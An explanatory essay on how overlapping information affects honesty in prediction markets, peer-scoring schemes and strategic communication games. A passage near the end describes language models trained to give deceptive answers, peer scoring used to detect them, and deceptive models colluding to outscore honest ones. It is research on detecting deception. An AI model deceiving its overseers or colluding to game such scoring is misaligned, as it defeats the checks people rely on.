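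These results all depend on the logarithmic score. The formula uses the symmetry of mutual information (A is as informative about B as B is about A), and Kong and Schoenebeck note that the equivalent measures for other scoring rules may not be symmetric. For example, with a 90% prior and scoring by squared error, the 80% forecasters' signals are complements, so Alice would do better to wait until Bob had spoken.

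### The general theorems

Chen and Waggoner replace these patterns with the substitutes condition, and their result covers any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score). They call an equilibrium *all-rush* if each trader reveals all her information before the next newcomer's first chance to trade. A trader may skip a turn if nobody new arrives before her next one, because waiting doesn't reduce her payoff.

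Their first theorem assumes that the signals are distinguishable and strict, strong substitutes. "Strict" means that holding back any part of a signal makes the others' signals strictly more valuable. Under these assumptions, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is all-rush for every set of traders and every order of trading.

The argument is easiest to follow with three moves, in which Alice goes first, Bob second and Alice third. Let A′ be what Alice reveals in her first move. Bob then earns at least V(A′, B) − V(A′). If A′ is less than her full signal and the signals are strict, strong substitutes, this is more than V(A, B) − V(A), the amount he would earn after a full report. The total to be shared is V(A, B) − V(none), so Alice ends up with less than V(A) − V(none). She could have earned V(A) − V(none) by revealing her full signal first and then not trading again, so holding back is never her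 best response.

For longer markets, Chen and Waggoner work backward from the last trade. At each step they compare a trader who holds back some information for later with one who reveals everything now and never trades again. The second trader's earnings don't depend on how anyone reacts, so the theorem covers every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, including those that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

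The second theorem is a converse. If distinguishable signals are not strong substitutes, they can be divided between two traders so that the order Alice, Bob, Alice has no all-rush equilibrium. (This theorem uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires sensible play after unexpected moves.) When the condition fails, some partial report A′ leaves Bob less to earn than a full report would, so Alice prefers to make that report and collect the rest on her last move.

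For example, the forecasters' signals are weak but not strong substitutes for the decision to act for +1 or −2. Suppose a market pays the two forecasters for improving that decision, plus a tiny payment based on squared error to make the rule strictly proper. Alice earns 0.20 if she reveals her signal first and 0.08 if she waits, but 0.22 if she blurs her first report by saying "no" two of every seven times she sees "yes".

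Chen and Waggoner's other two theorems concern complements. If distinguishable signals are strict, strong complements, then in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium traders delay as long as they can. Each trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has taken that turn. If the signals are not strong complements, some market has no equilibrium with this delay. The stricter notion of equilibrium matters here because staying silent is profitable only if the others go on to reveal what they know. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, had already found this delay for independent signals, and called it probably the least desirable outcome for a market meant to gather information.

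The delay theorem is also relevant to bluffing, because a trader who bluffs in equilibrium might earn more by waiting. Chen and colleagues describe a market on whether two fair coins both land heads, in which Alice's first move must be either honest or a pretense that her coin landed heads. In equilibrium, she pretends one time in three when she has tails. The false move initially earns her one bit less than honesty. Half the time, Bob has heads and raises the forecast to 75%, and she then earns two bits by dropping it to zero, so on average bluffing earns her the same as honesty. Her average earnings in this equilibrium are only about 0.42 bits. If the rules let her say nothing on her first move, she would earn 0.50.

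Many markets have signals that are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements, so the theorems don't cover them. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) note that earlier work had not settled what Alice does in such markets. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give a partial answer in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, where they show that Alice sometimes does best by revealing some of her information first and the rest last, even if she has only a single bit.

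Chen and Waggoner apply the same reasoning to two schemes that don't look like markets. One is a machine-learning contest that pays each entrant for reducing the error of a shared model on test data. The other is a question-and-answer forum where the asker sets a secret random threshold and rewards the person whose answer raises the total value of the answers past it. An answer's chance of winning is proportional to the value it adds to earlier answers, so people with substitutable knowledge answer early and people with complementary knowledge wait.

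### Late or never

These theorems are about when information reaches the forecast. In 2012, Michael Ostrovsky studied whether it ever does in markets with unlimited rounds of trading. He found that the answer depends on whether the security (the asset whose payoff depends on the outcome) is *separable*. A security is not separable if, under some prior, all the traders could agree on an expected payoff that differs from the one their pooled information implies. The exact XOR is the standard example of a non-separable security. If the security is separable, the price approaches the pooled estimate in every equilibrium, whether the signals are substitutes or complements.

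Eventual convergence may be too slow to help someone with a deadline. Chen and colleagues prove that if signals are independent, each signal always adds something to the others, and there is no final round, then no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. They propose shrinking the payments for later trades by a constant factor, so that traders earn less by waiting. With two traders, the forecast's expected distance from the pooled estimate then falls exponentially.

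Ostrovsky's result also depends on how traders handle uncertainty. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that separable securities may fail to combine traders' information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The price can then depend on the starting price set by the uninformed market maker. They observed the same problems in an experiment with prediction markets.

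### What traders did in the laboratory

The closest test of the rush and delay predictions is Jian and Sami's *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2012). They ran market scoring rules with two traders, each holding a signal with two possible values. The signals were conditionally independent in some markets and independent in others. The traders traded in a fixed order in some markets and whenever they liked in others.

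When traders moved in a fixed order, the theory's predictions held fairly well. Traders with complementary signals delayed more, and information reached the price more slowly. Jian and Sami did not find the extra bluffing they expected with complements, but this fits the later delay theorems, which predict that traders will stay silent. The predictions failed in markets without a fixed order, and Jian and Sami found that these markets also aggregated information less accurately. Most real prediction markets have no fixed order.

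Prices departed from the theory even where the comparison came out as predicted. The theorems predict full revelation by the last trade for both substitutes and complements, but Schnitzlein, Chelley-Steeley and Steeley (2024), in *Conflicting versus reinforcing private information, information aggregation, and the time series properties*, note that aggregation was incomplete in all of Jian and Sami's treatments and that traders did not improve with practice during the session.

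Chen and Kwasnica, in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, kept the signals the same but changed how the security's payoff depended on them. Each of five traders received an independent clue, "G" or "B". The majority security paid 150 if most of the clues were "G" and 50 otherwise. The parity security paid 150 if the number of "G" clues was odd (a five-person XOR) and 50 otherwise. They ran five sessions with the majority security and six with the parity security, each with eight trading periods. The price was the average of the traders' bids, for up to ten rounds, rather than the output of a scoring rule. A price of 100 reflected no private information and was always 50 away from the payoff.

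| | Majority security | Parity security |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error across sessions | 41 | 52 |
| Periods ending with an error of 25 or less | 42.5% | 10.4% |
| Periods ending with an error above 50 | 35% | 50% |

The parity markets ended on the wrong side of 100 half the time, no better than chance. The majority markets did better but fell far short of the model Chen and Kwasnica were testing, in which honest traders reach the correct price in the second round. Only 6.5% of first bids for the majority security were close to what the bidder's clue implied. Because the clues were independent, they were complements under the logarithmic score for both securities, mildly so for the majority and as strongly as possible for parity. The experiment therefore does not compare substitutes with complements.

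Strategic delay can't explain all of these shortfalls. In Schnitzlein and colleagues' own experiment, an asset was worth 100 plus three independent draws between −6 and +6, and each trader knew one draw. One version used a scoring-rule market in which each trader made a single prediction, so nobody could gain by waiting. Prices still captured only part of the information when the draws pointed the same way. When the draws conflicted, trading made prices no more accurate than a constant guess of 100, and with experienced traders more than a third of final prices were on the wrong side of 100. Many traders gave up some expected profit to reduce their risk, which the theorems rule out by assumption.

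Other work suggests that these results are typical. Schnitzlein and colleagues cite Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets of various kinds, in which prices usually reflected less than 30% of traders' private information. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) repeated a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder in which traders with complementary clues had seemed to pool them successfully, but they could not reproduce the result. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts, at least when trades have a fixed order, much better than it supports the prediction that substitutes lead traders to reveal all their information immediately.

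### When a trader has something else to gain

These theorems assume that traders care only about the payment for accuracy. Suppose the pharmacist runs a market on whether the drug works and will stock it if the forecast is high enough. The manufacturer's representative has seen "no" and believes the probability is 20%, but on his only trade he moves the forecast to 80%. This lowers his expected score by 1.2 bits compared with posting 20%. If the market pays $100 a bit, his expected loss is $120, which a commission of a few thousand dollars would easily cover. The overlap between his signal and the other advisers' doesn't change that loss, which depends only on his belief and the forecast he posts.

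Overlap may still help the pharmacist if traders with no such stake move after him. They profit by correcting his forecast if they know enough to tell that it is wrong. But they also have to decide how much of his forecast to believe, and his honest "yes" now looks the same as a false one.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, study this problem in a market where one trader benefits from a high forecast. If everyone knows about her stake, the market often has equilibria in which it still gathers all the information. In these, when she has good news, she raises the forecast above what her evidence justifies, far enough that doing the same with bad news would lose her too much money. In other equilibria, she posts the same forecast whatever she knows, and her information is lost. If the other traders are unsure whether she has a stake, and it would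 be large if she did, she can no longer earn their trust by raising the forecast further than her evidence justifies.

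## If the outcome is never observed and reports are scored against other reports

A market scoring rule can't pay anyone until the outcome is known, and many outcomes never will be. The pharmacist can find out how her patients fare on the new drug, but not how the same patients would have fared without it. People who make forecasts about the next century will die before they can be paid. In such cases, a sponsor can only compare people's reports with each other.

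The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 peer-scoring schemes and uses a picture of an Iberian lynx to show the problem with this one. Someone who recognizes the species but doubts that her partner will is more likely to be paid for answering "lynx" than "Iberian lynx". The scheme therefore discourages people from reporting what only some of them know, which is what the sponsor wants to hear.

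*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying for the mutual information between two people's reports instead. Answers that ignore the signals earn nothing, and garbling an honest answer can lower the payment but never raise it. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) gives a version for a single question, in which honesty is an equilibrium if the prior is known and the signals are conditionally independent. Each person's expected payment is the mutual information between the two signals, which equals the premium for going first in an ordinary logarithmic market. The scheme therefore pays only for overlap, and two people with independent signals would earn nothing.

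### How the market settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that both rewards honesty and combines the reports into one forecast. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, posts a new probability and does not return.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
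3. The last forecaster becomes the *reference agent*, and her forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k forecasters, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee. The market scores everyone before them against the reference agent's forecast.

If a forecaster finds the forecast at m and moves it to q, and the final forecast is r, she receives

payment = r log₂(q / m) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − m))

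This payment is the average of what an ordinary logarithmic market would pay her if the event happened and if it didn't, with weights r and 1 − r. A sponsor who wants to score about 100 forecasters and pay another 20 a flat fee would close the market with probability 1/120 after each forecast. Each forecaster then has about an 85% chance of being scored.

### Why exaggeration can pay

The reference agent sees the earlier forecasts and learns from them, so a forecaster can influence the final forecast, which determines her pay. She wants it to match hers but also to be nearly certain, because two people who agree on 99% score better than two who agree on 49%.

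Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 50%. The first forecaster's signal usually lowers her probability to 49%, but one time in fifty it raises her probability to 99%, as if she had found a decisive document. The only later forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster finds no document and honestly posts 49%, she earns almost nothing. If she posts 99% instead, the second forecaster believes her and stays close to 99%, and the first forecaster earns 0.92 bits.

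In general, let p be the forecaster's true belief and q the belief she pretends to have. If she is honest and others believe her, she expects the final forecast to equal p on average, because she can't predict which way new evidence will move a belief based on everything she knows. If she lies, she expects it to be p + Δ. The *adjustment term* Δ can be written as

Δ = (q − p) × U

where U is the share of the uncertainty at q, measured by variance, that someone who believed her would expect the reference agent's own signals to leave. If the reference agent has no signals of her own, U is 1 and the final forecast simply repeats the lie. If her signals reveal the state, U is 0 and the lie has no effect.

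The expected gain from lying is then

gain = Δ × [ log₂(q / (1 − q)) − log₂(m / (1 − m)) ] − D(p, q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much the lie would lower the forecaster's expected score if it had no influence on the final forecast. The first term is the benefit of influence, which grows with Δ and with how far she moves the forecast in log-odds. If the forecast starts at 50%, a lie can raise her expected score only if it is further from 50% than her true belief.

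### How later signals shrink the influence

In an ordinary prediction market, substitutes discourage traders from waiting. Here nobody trades twice, so waiting isn't possible. Substitutes instead limit how far one person can mislead those who come after her.

By substitutes, Srinivasan and colleagues mean signals that are conditionally independent given the state. They measure how informative a signal is by its *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, which is the sum, over the signal's possible values, of the square root of (probability if the event happens × probability if it doesn't). It is 1 for a useless signal and 0 for one that always reveals the state. Suppose every signal's coefficient is at most 1 − δ, and every signal value has a probability of at least η in either state. If the reference agent has k signals that the sender can't see, then

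|Δ| ≤ ¼ × [ (1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η) ] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

The limit falls exponentially with k. For forecasters who are right 80% of the time, the coefficient is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so each additional signal lowers the limit by a fifth. Weaker signals lower it far more slowly. About 219 forecasters who are right 60% of the time shrink the last factor as much as 20 who are right 80% of the time.

The table applies these formulas to two lies in a market that starts at 50%. In the first, a forecaster whose signal is 80% accurate sees "no" but reports "yes", so she believes the probability is 20% and posts 80%. In the second, the forecaster from the earlier example pretends to have found the document. In both cases, the reference agent's own signals are independent and 80% accurate.

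| Reference agent's own signals | Shift in final forecast from a false "yes" | Theorem's limit on that shift | Gain from a false "yes" (bits) | Gain from inventing the document (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.75 | −0.32 | +0.85 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.61 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.011 | −1.19 | −2.34 |

The false "yes" raises the expected final forecast from 20% to 64% with one later signal, to 34% with five, and to barely above 20% with twenty. This lie never benefits the sender, because 80% is no further from 50% than 20% is. Inventing the document does benefit the sender when the reference agent has up to three signals of her own, but not when she has four.

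Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that truth-telling can be exactly optimal with a finite number of later signals. A liar has to imitate some signal she could have received, so she can't shade her forecast by a tiny amount. She therefore loses at least a minimum amount by lying, and with enough later signals her gain from lying is smaller than that loss. Their formula requires six later signals for 80% forecasters. For a sponsor who doesn't know how far apart the possible signals are, Srinivasan and colleagues offer an approximate result, in which no forecaster can gain more than a chosen small amount by lying.

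The exact result fails when the forecast is close to 0 or 100%, because the proof overlooks how small the expected loss from lying becomes there. Suppose six forecasters who are each right 80% of the time have all reported "yes", which takes the forecast to 99.98%, and a seventh also sees "yes". If the reference agent has six further signals, the seventh expects to earn about 0.0002 bits more by reporting "no", because the market pays for moving the forecast and an honest "yes" would hardly move it. The gain is trivial, but it makes truth-telling only approximately optimal unless the sponsor keeps the forecast away from the extremes.

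### When the final forecast is a poor guide to the truth

These results assume that all the forecasters share a prior and know how each other's signals work, so each can deduce the earlier signals from the earlier forecasts. Lehmann notes that in published data people often start from very different priors. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) prove in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that, for a related scheme, honesty can still be approximately optimal if there are many participants and their priors are a representative sample from one population.

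Conditional independence is harder to do without. Suppose twenty advisers have all read the same trial report, which has an 80% chance of being right. If they treat their views as independent signals, they will push the forecast almost to certainty, and one time in five they will be wrong. The market would still pay them as if they were right, and nobody would find out because nobody observes the outcome. Language models may be especially prone to such shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that models trading in experimental markets of ten tended to fail together on hard questions.

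Later forecasters also have to be honest. The flat fee gives the last few no reason to lie, but their only reason to tell the truth is that they don't know the market is about to close. If the manufacturer's representative comes last, his forecast determines everyone else's pay, and he will never be penalized for a false one because the outcome is never observed. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the last trader as "extremely powerful" and adds that it would be tricky to open such a market to everyone. With anonymous entry, one person could post an early forecast and several of the later ones. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference agents' forecasts, or reserving the last k places for trusted people if the sponsor has them.

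Even when honest people are available, the market has other equilibria. If everyone expects the rest to repeat the same number, nobody gains by posting a different one. Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate this equilibrium, but they make it unattractive, because a forecaster who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing. The exception is the first forecaster. If she moves the forecast from 50% to 100% and everyone repeats it, she earns a full bit, the most that the market can pay all its scored forecasters combined. A group that agreed in advance to split the money would therefore do at least as well this way as by being honest. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out gains for someone who lies alone.

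Scoring each forecaster against whoever comes a fixed number of places later would let the sponsor pay people sooner, but it would also make collusion much more lucrative. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0 and 100%, so that each one completely reverses the previous forecast and still matches her reference agent, and their payments would be unlimited. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

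### Tests with people

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing their market to future work, but researchers have tested simpler kinds of peer scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. The first was rewarded for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records, the second was rewarded for predicting outcomes, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. Lehmann points out that participants may have expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than themselves, and that the scheme might work less well between equals. The self-resolving market also depends on a well-informed reference agent.

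Karger and colleagues recognize that their scheme can discourage people from using private knowledge. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language does better to ignore it if the people whose forecasts she is trying to predict won't have seen it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

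Lehmann also describes a less encouraging experiment from 2014, in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones, and a control group on a fixed wage was more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and the fixed wage had an advantage because honesty took no effort. Still, Lehmann considers the evidence for peer-scoring schemes too sparse and weak to recommend them yet.

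### Uses with language models

Qiu and colleagues applied peer scoring to language models. A separate "expert" model predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the resulting increase in the log-probability that the expert assigns to the first participant's answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the retraining used no answer key. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as a direct judge worked less well.

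Peer scoring was also better at detecting deception when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. But the scores were not always a good guide to accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

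Collusion remained a problem. With four 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses another measure of mutual information and proves that honesty is optimal against honest peers. However, a model that always says "true" for "false" and vice versa scores as high as an honest one.

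Another approach is to settle the market on evidence instead of opinion. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market on questions such as which of two language models is better at a given task. Traders can submit test questions with answers as well as forecasts. Once enough questions have come in, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. Hossain and colleagues prove that it is approximately optimal for traders to submit all their evidence and report their true beliefs, whatever the other traders do. The proof assumes that traders may withhold evidence but not fabricate it, so the paper proposes that a language model check the submissions and that traders stake money on disputes.

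## If senders want to influence the decision and make no commitments

Each of the pharmacist's advisers wants her to make a particular decision, and none is paid for accuracy. Each chooses what to tell her after seeing his own evidence. If the others report honestly, overlapping evidence usually means that any one adviser's report changes her mind less. Whether this makes him more honest depends on what he would lose by lying.

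### When lying is costly

Suppose the receiver wants to estimate a quantity, such as the drug's average benefit. Her prior for it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of n senders has a measurement of it with an independent normal error, also with variance 1. If she saw every measurement, her best estimate would be

estimate = (sum of the measurements) / (n + 1)

because her prior counts for as much as one measurement. Each measurement therefore has weight 1/(n + 1).

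Now suppose that each sender gains b for every unit by which her estimate rises, and that exaggerating by x costs him kx²/2 in effort, risk of exposure or discomfort. His net gain from exaggerating is

bx/(n + 1) − kx²/2

which is largest when x = b / (k(n + 1)). A lone sender exaggerates by half of b/k, and each of nine senders exaggerates by only a tenth of it.

A receiver who knows b and k can subtract the exaggeration and recover every measurement, so the senders incur the penalty for lying without misleading her. If she takes the reports at face value, she overestimates by 25% of b/k with one sender and 9% with nine. If she can't tell how much each sender stands to gain, his exaggeration acts as extra noise. Suppose each sender's b/k is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A lone sender's exaggeration then adds 0.21 to the variance of his error.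 With nine senders, each one's exaggeration adds only 0.01.

The improvement comes from the overlap, not just from the number of senders. If each sender knew a separate, independent part of the quantity, and the receiver added the parts up, every report would have weight 1 and every sender would exaggerate by b/k, however many senders there were. With complements, adding a sender can increase the incentive to lie, as it does for the adviser with the company's distorted sales figures. If true sales and the accounting error have equal variance, his report has weight 1/2 by itself. Once the second adviser reveals the size of the error, his report has weight 1, so he exaggerates twice as much.

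In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a more general result. Their sender wants the receiver to assign a high probability to an event, and the receiver also has independent evidence. In the equilibrium they study, most senders exaggerate by an amount the receiver can correct for, but those with the strongest evidence all send the highest possible message, so she can't tell them apart. Better independent evidence makes this top group smaller and reduces the lying costs every sender incurs. If the evidence comes from a second sender, each sender reveals more when the other does.

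This result assumes that the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. When it doesn't, better evidence can raise the incentive to lie, as Kartik and colleagues show with examples. The payoff from a sale is not proportional, because the sale depends on whether the pharmacist's belief crosses a threshold. For the receiver who needs 90% confidence before acting, one forecaster's false "yes" is not enough by itself, but it makes her act if the other forecaster honestly says "yes".

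### When lying is free

With no lying cost, the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* reduces to cheap talk. A biased sender then has no reason to avoid distortion except the risk of moving the receiver further than he wants, and overlap in the senders' information reduces that risk.

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) uses a model in which this is easy to calculate. The state θ, such as the share of patients who would benefit from the drug, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each sender sees a signal that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, as if he had treated one random patient. The receiver wants her action to match θ and loses the squared distance between them. The sender wants it to match θ + b, where b is his bias.

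If the receiver has no signal of her own and hears N honest reports, of which l are 1, her best estimate is (l + 1)/(N + 2). Suppose d other senders are honest and ours has seen a 0. By reporting 1, he raises her estimate by

δ = 1/(d + 3)

If he is honest, her action falls short of his ideal by b on average, which costs him b² beyond the uncertainty nobody can remove. If he lies, he misses his ideal by δ − b instead. The lie therefore gains him

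b² − (δ − b)² = 2bδ − δ²

He tells the truth only if this is not positive, which means b ≤ δ/2 = 1/(2(d + 3)).

| Other honest senders | Value of his signal to the receiver | Shift from a lie | Largest bias at which he is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

The second column shows that the signals are substitutes, and the last column shows that honesty gets harder as more senders are honest. Consider a sender with a bias of 0.1 who has seen a 0. If he is the only sender, lying raises the receiver's estimate from 0.33 to 0.67, well past his ideal of 0.43, so he prefers the truth. With nine other honest senders, lying raises the estimate by only 0.083, which brings it closer to his ideal without passing it, so he prefers to lie.

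The sender's gain from a lie, 2bδ, is proportional to his influence, but his loss from overshooting, δ², is proportional to the square of his influence. As overlap reduces his influence, the loss therefore shrinks faster than the gain. In the earlier example, the loss from exaggerating didn't depend on the sender's influence, so overlap reduced only the gain.

The threshold also limits how much the receiver can learn. If every sender has bias b, at most 1/(2b) − 2 of them can be honest in the same equilibrium. Her expected squared error with N honest reports is 1/(6(N + 2)), so it can't fall below b/3, however many senders there are. With a bias of 0.1, she gets at most three honest reports, which leave an error of 0.033. A hundred honest reports would reduce the error to 0.0016, but a hundred senders with that bias would not all be honest in equilibrium. Extra senders don't hurt her, because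 she can ignore them. These limits apply when each sender either tells the truth or sends the same message whatever they see. Galeotti and colleagues find that, in some cases, an additional sender can reveal a little information by randomizing.

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) had already found the same pattern in a model of a policymaker who polls constituents with different ideologies. Everyone can answer truthfully in a small poll, but only centrists do in a large one. Statistics that don't account for strategic answers are therefore biased and give the wrong margin of error in large polls.

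Even a small penalty for lying can restore honesty in large groups. Suppose a lie reduces the payoff of the sender with a bias of 0.1 by a fixed 0.005, half of the most he could gain from lying. If at most two other senders are honest, he is honest too, because a lie would move the decision further than he wants. If 3 to 31 others are honest, he lies. If 32 or more are honest, he is honest again, because a lie would move the decision too little to make up for the penalty.

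Complements can make honest cheap talk easier to sustain. Suppose each of two senders holds one bit of an XOR and neither knows the other's. If one lies about his bit, the receiver gets the state wrong, but the liar can't tell whether he is pushing her estimate up or down. A sender with bias b has an expected loss of 1 + b² if he lies and b² if he is honest, so he is honest whatever his bias. The pair of signals that did worst in the prediction market therefore does best here. The result fails if the second sender hears the first one's bit before reporting. He then knows the state and which way a lie would move her estimate, so he is honest only if his bias is at most one half.

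Honesty also depends on who else is listening. In another example from Galeotti and colleagues, a sender has to give two listeners the same message. He wants to raise one listener's action and lower the other's, so a lie that helps him with one hurts him with the other. If he disagrees more strongly with the second listener, he may be tempted to mislead her even though the lie hurts him with the first. An additional honest source for the second listener reduces his influence on her and can make him honest with both.

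The conflict can also arise when the senders make the decisions themselves. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) designed a laboratory game in which three people receive private signals about the return on contributions to a shared fund, exchange cheap-talk messages, and then decide how much to contribute. The group gains from honest messages, but each player gains by exaggerating the return so that the others contribute more.

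### When everyone knows the same thing

In the models above, the senders' errors are independent, so an unusual report may be an honest mistake. If all the senders have exactly the same information, a disagreement proves that someone has lied. With three or more senders, the receiver can follow the majority, so a lone liar has no effect and honesty is an equilibrium whatever the senders' biases. But this equilibrium is fragile, because a lone liar also loses nothing, and if they all want the same sale, they would do better by lying together.

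Two senders are harder to deal with, because the receiver can't tell which one lied. Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise*, study two biased experts who know the state exactly and speak in turn. Their model has no equilibrium in which the experts reveal everything. Consulting the second expert never helps the receiver if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. The experts' information overlaps completely in both cases, so the difference comes from how their interests compare.

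Marco Battaglini found a way around this problem when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose the pharmacist must decide how much of the drug to buy and how to divide it between two clinics. The manufacturer's representative wants a large order but doesn't care about the division, while the specialist wants more for her own clinic but doesn't care about the total. So the pharmacist can ask the representative about the division and the specialist about the total. Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008), in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, note that Battaglini later extended this approach to experts with imperfect signals. If the signals are accurate enough, or there are enough experts, the receiver comes close to her first-best utility. But she has to know the experts' preferences, and they have to differ.

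Small changes in assumptions can undo full revelation. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that if the conflict between the senders and the receiver is moderate, even a tiny probability of "disagreement states" can eliminate all communication in a model that would otherwise have full revelation. In this model, the receiver can't fully learn the state even from arbitrarily many senders.

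*On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) models two partly informed experts and finds that partial correlation between their errors makes the conditions for truth-telling stricter. But if the experts' biases are uncertain, high correlation may discipline a strongly biased one. Honesty can therefore become harder to sustain as overlap grows, then easier once overlap is high enough.

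### When senders can withhold evidence but not fake it

A manufacturer may risk prosecution if he falsifies a trial report for a regulator, but he may be able to withhold it. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study senders who can reveal or conceal their evidence but can't alter it. The state is binary, and the senders' signals are conditionally independent given the state. Each sender wants the receiver to assign as high, or as low, a probability as possible to a given state. Some senders have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, so a silent sender isn't necessarily hiding unfavorable evidence.

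If revealing and concealing are both free, adding a second sender doesn't change what the first one reveals. Each sender reveals his evidence if it is better for him than the conclusion the receiver would draw from his silence, because giving her the most favorable starting point is best for him whatever the others report. The receiver therefore gains the second sender's evidence without losing any of the first's.

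Costs change this by creating a gap between what a silent sender believes and what the receiver concludes from his silence. Kartik and colleagues use their earlier theorem that a person expects further evidence to bring someone else's belief closer to his own. If you think a rumor is false and a friend thinks it is true, you expect an investigation to change your friend's mind more than your friend expects it to.

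Suppose a sender wants the receiver to assign a high probability to an event, and has evidence that makes it 60%. If he stays silent, the receiver will believe 40%. Revealing the evidence reduces his payoff by 0.2, so he is indifferent between revealing it, which gives him 0.6 − 0.2, and staying silent, which gives him 0.4. Now suppose the receiver also hears from a forecaster who is 80% accurate. The sender thinks the forecaster will probably support him, so he expects the receiver's probability after his own silence to be 47% instead of 40%. His expected payoff from revealing is still 0.4, so he now prefers to stay silent.

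If concealing evidence lowers the sender's payoff instead, the effect reverses. Suppose the evidence makes the probability 40%, silence leads the receiver to believe it is 60%, and concealment lowers the sender's payoff by 0.2. The sender is again indifferent between revealing and concealing. With the forecaster present, he expects the receiver to believe only 53% if he stays silent, so he reveals the evidence.

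| | Sender's belief | Receiver's belief after silence, no forecaster | Sender's forecast of her belief, with forecaster | Sender's choice with forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing costs 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 47% | Conceals |
| Concealing costs 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 53% | Reveals |

Economists would call the senders' disclosures *strategic substitutes* when revealing is costly and *strategic complements* when concealing is costly. These terms describe how one sender's disclosure affects another's incentive to disclose, and they are distinct from information substitutes and complements. Signals with the same overlap can make disclosures strategic substitutes or strategic complements, depending on which message is costly.

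With concealment costs, an additional sender always helps the receiver, because she gets his evidence and more of everyone else's. With disclosure costs, an additional sender may leave her worse off. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the state is a fair coin toss. A sender has evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is conclusive in 30% of those cases and 70% accurate in the rest, and revealing it costs him 0.36. A single sender reveals any evidence that favors him, and the receiver's expected squared error is 0.186. If she consults two senders with opposite biases, each reveals only conclusive evidence in his favor, and her error rises to 0.190. Raising the cost to 0.38 can bring her error back down to 0.186, because there is then an equilibrium that serves her as well as the best one with a single sender.

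Disclosure is costly in litigation, because lawyers must find, check and redact documents. Legal duties to disclose make concealment costly instead. In 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A hospital might therefore gain more from a second adviser if it penalizes concealment than if it demands expensive paperwork with every submission.

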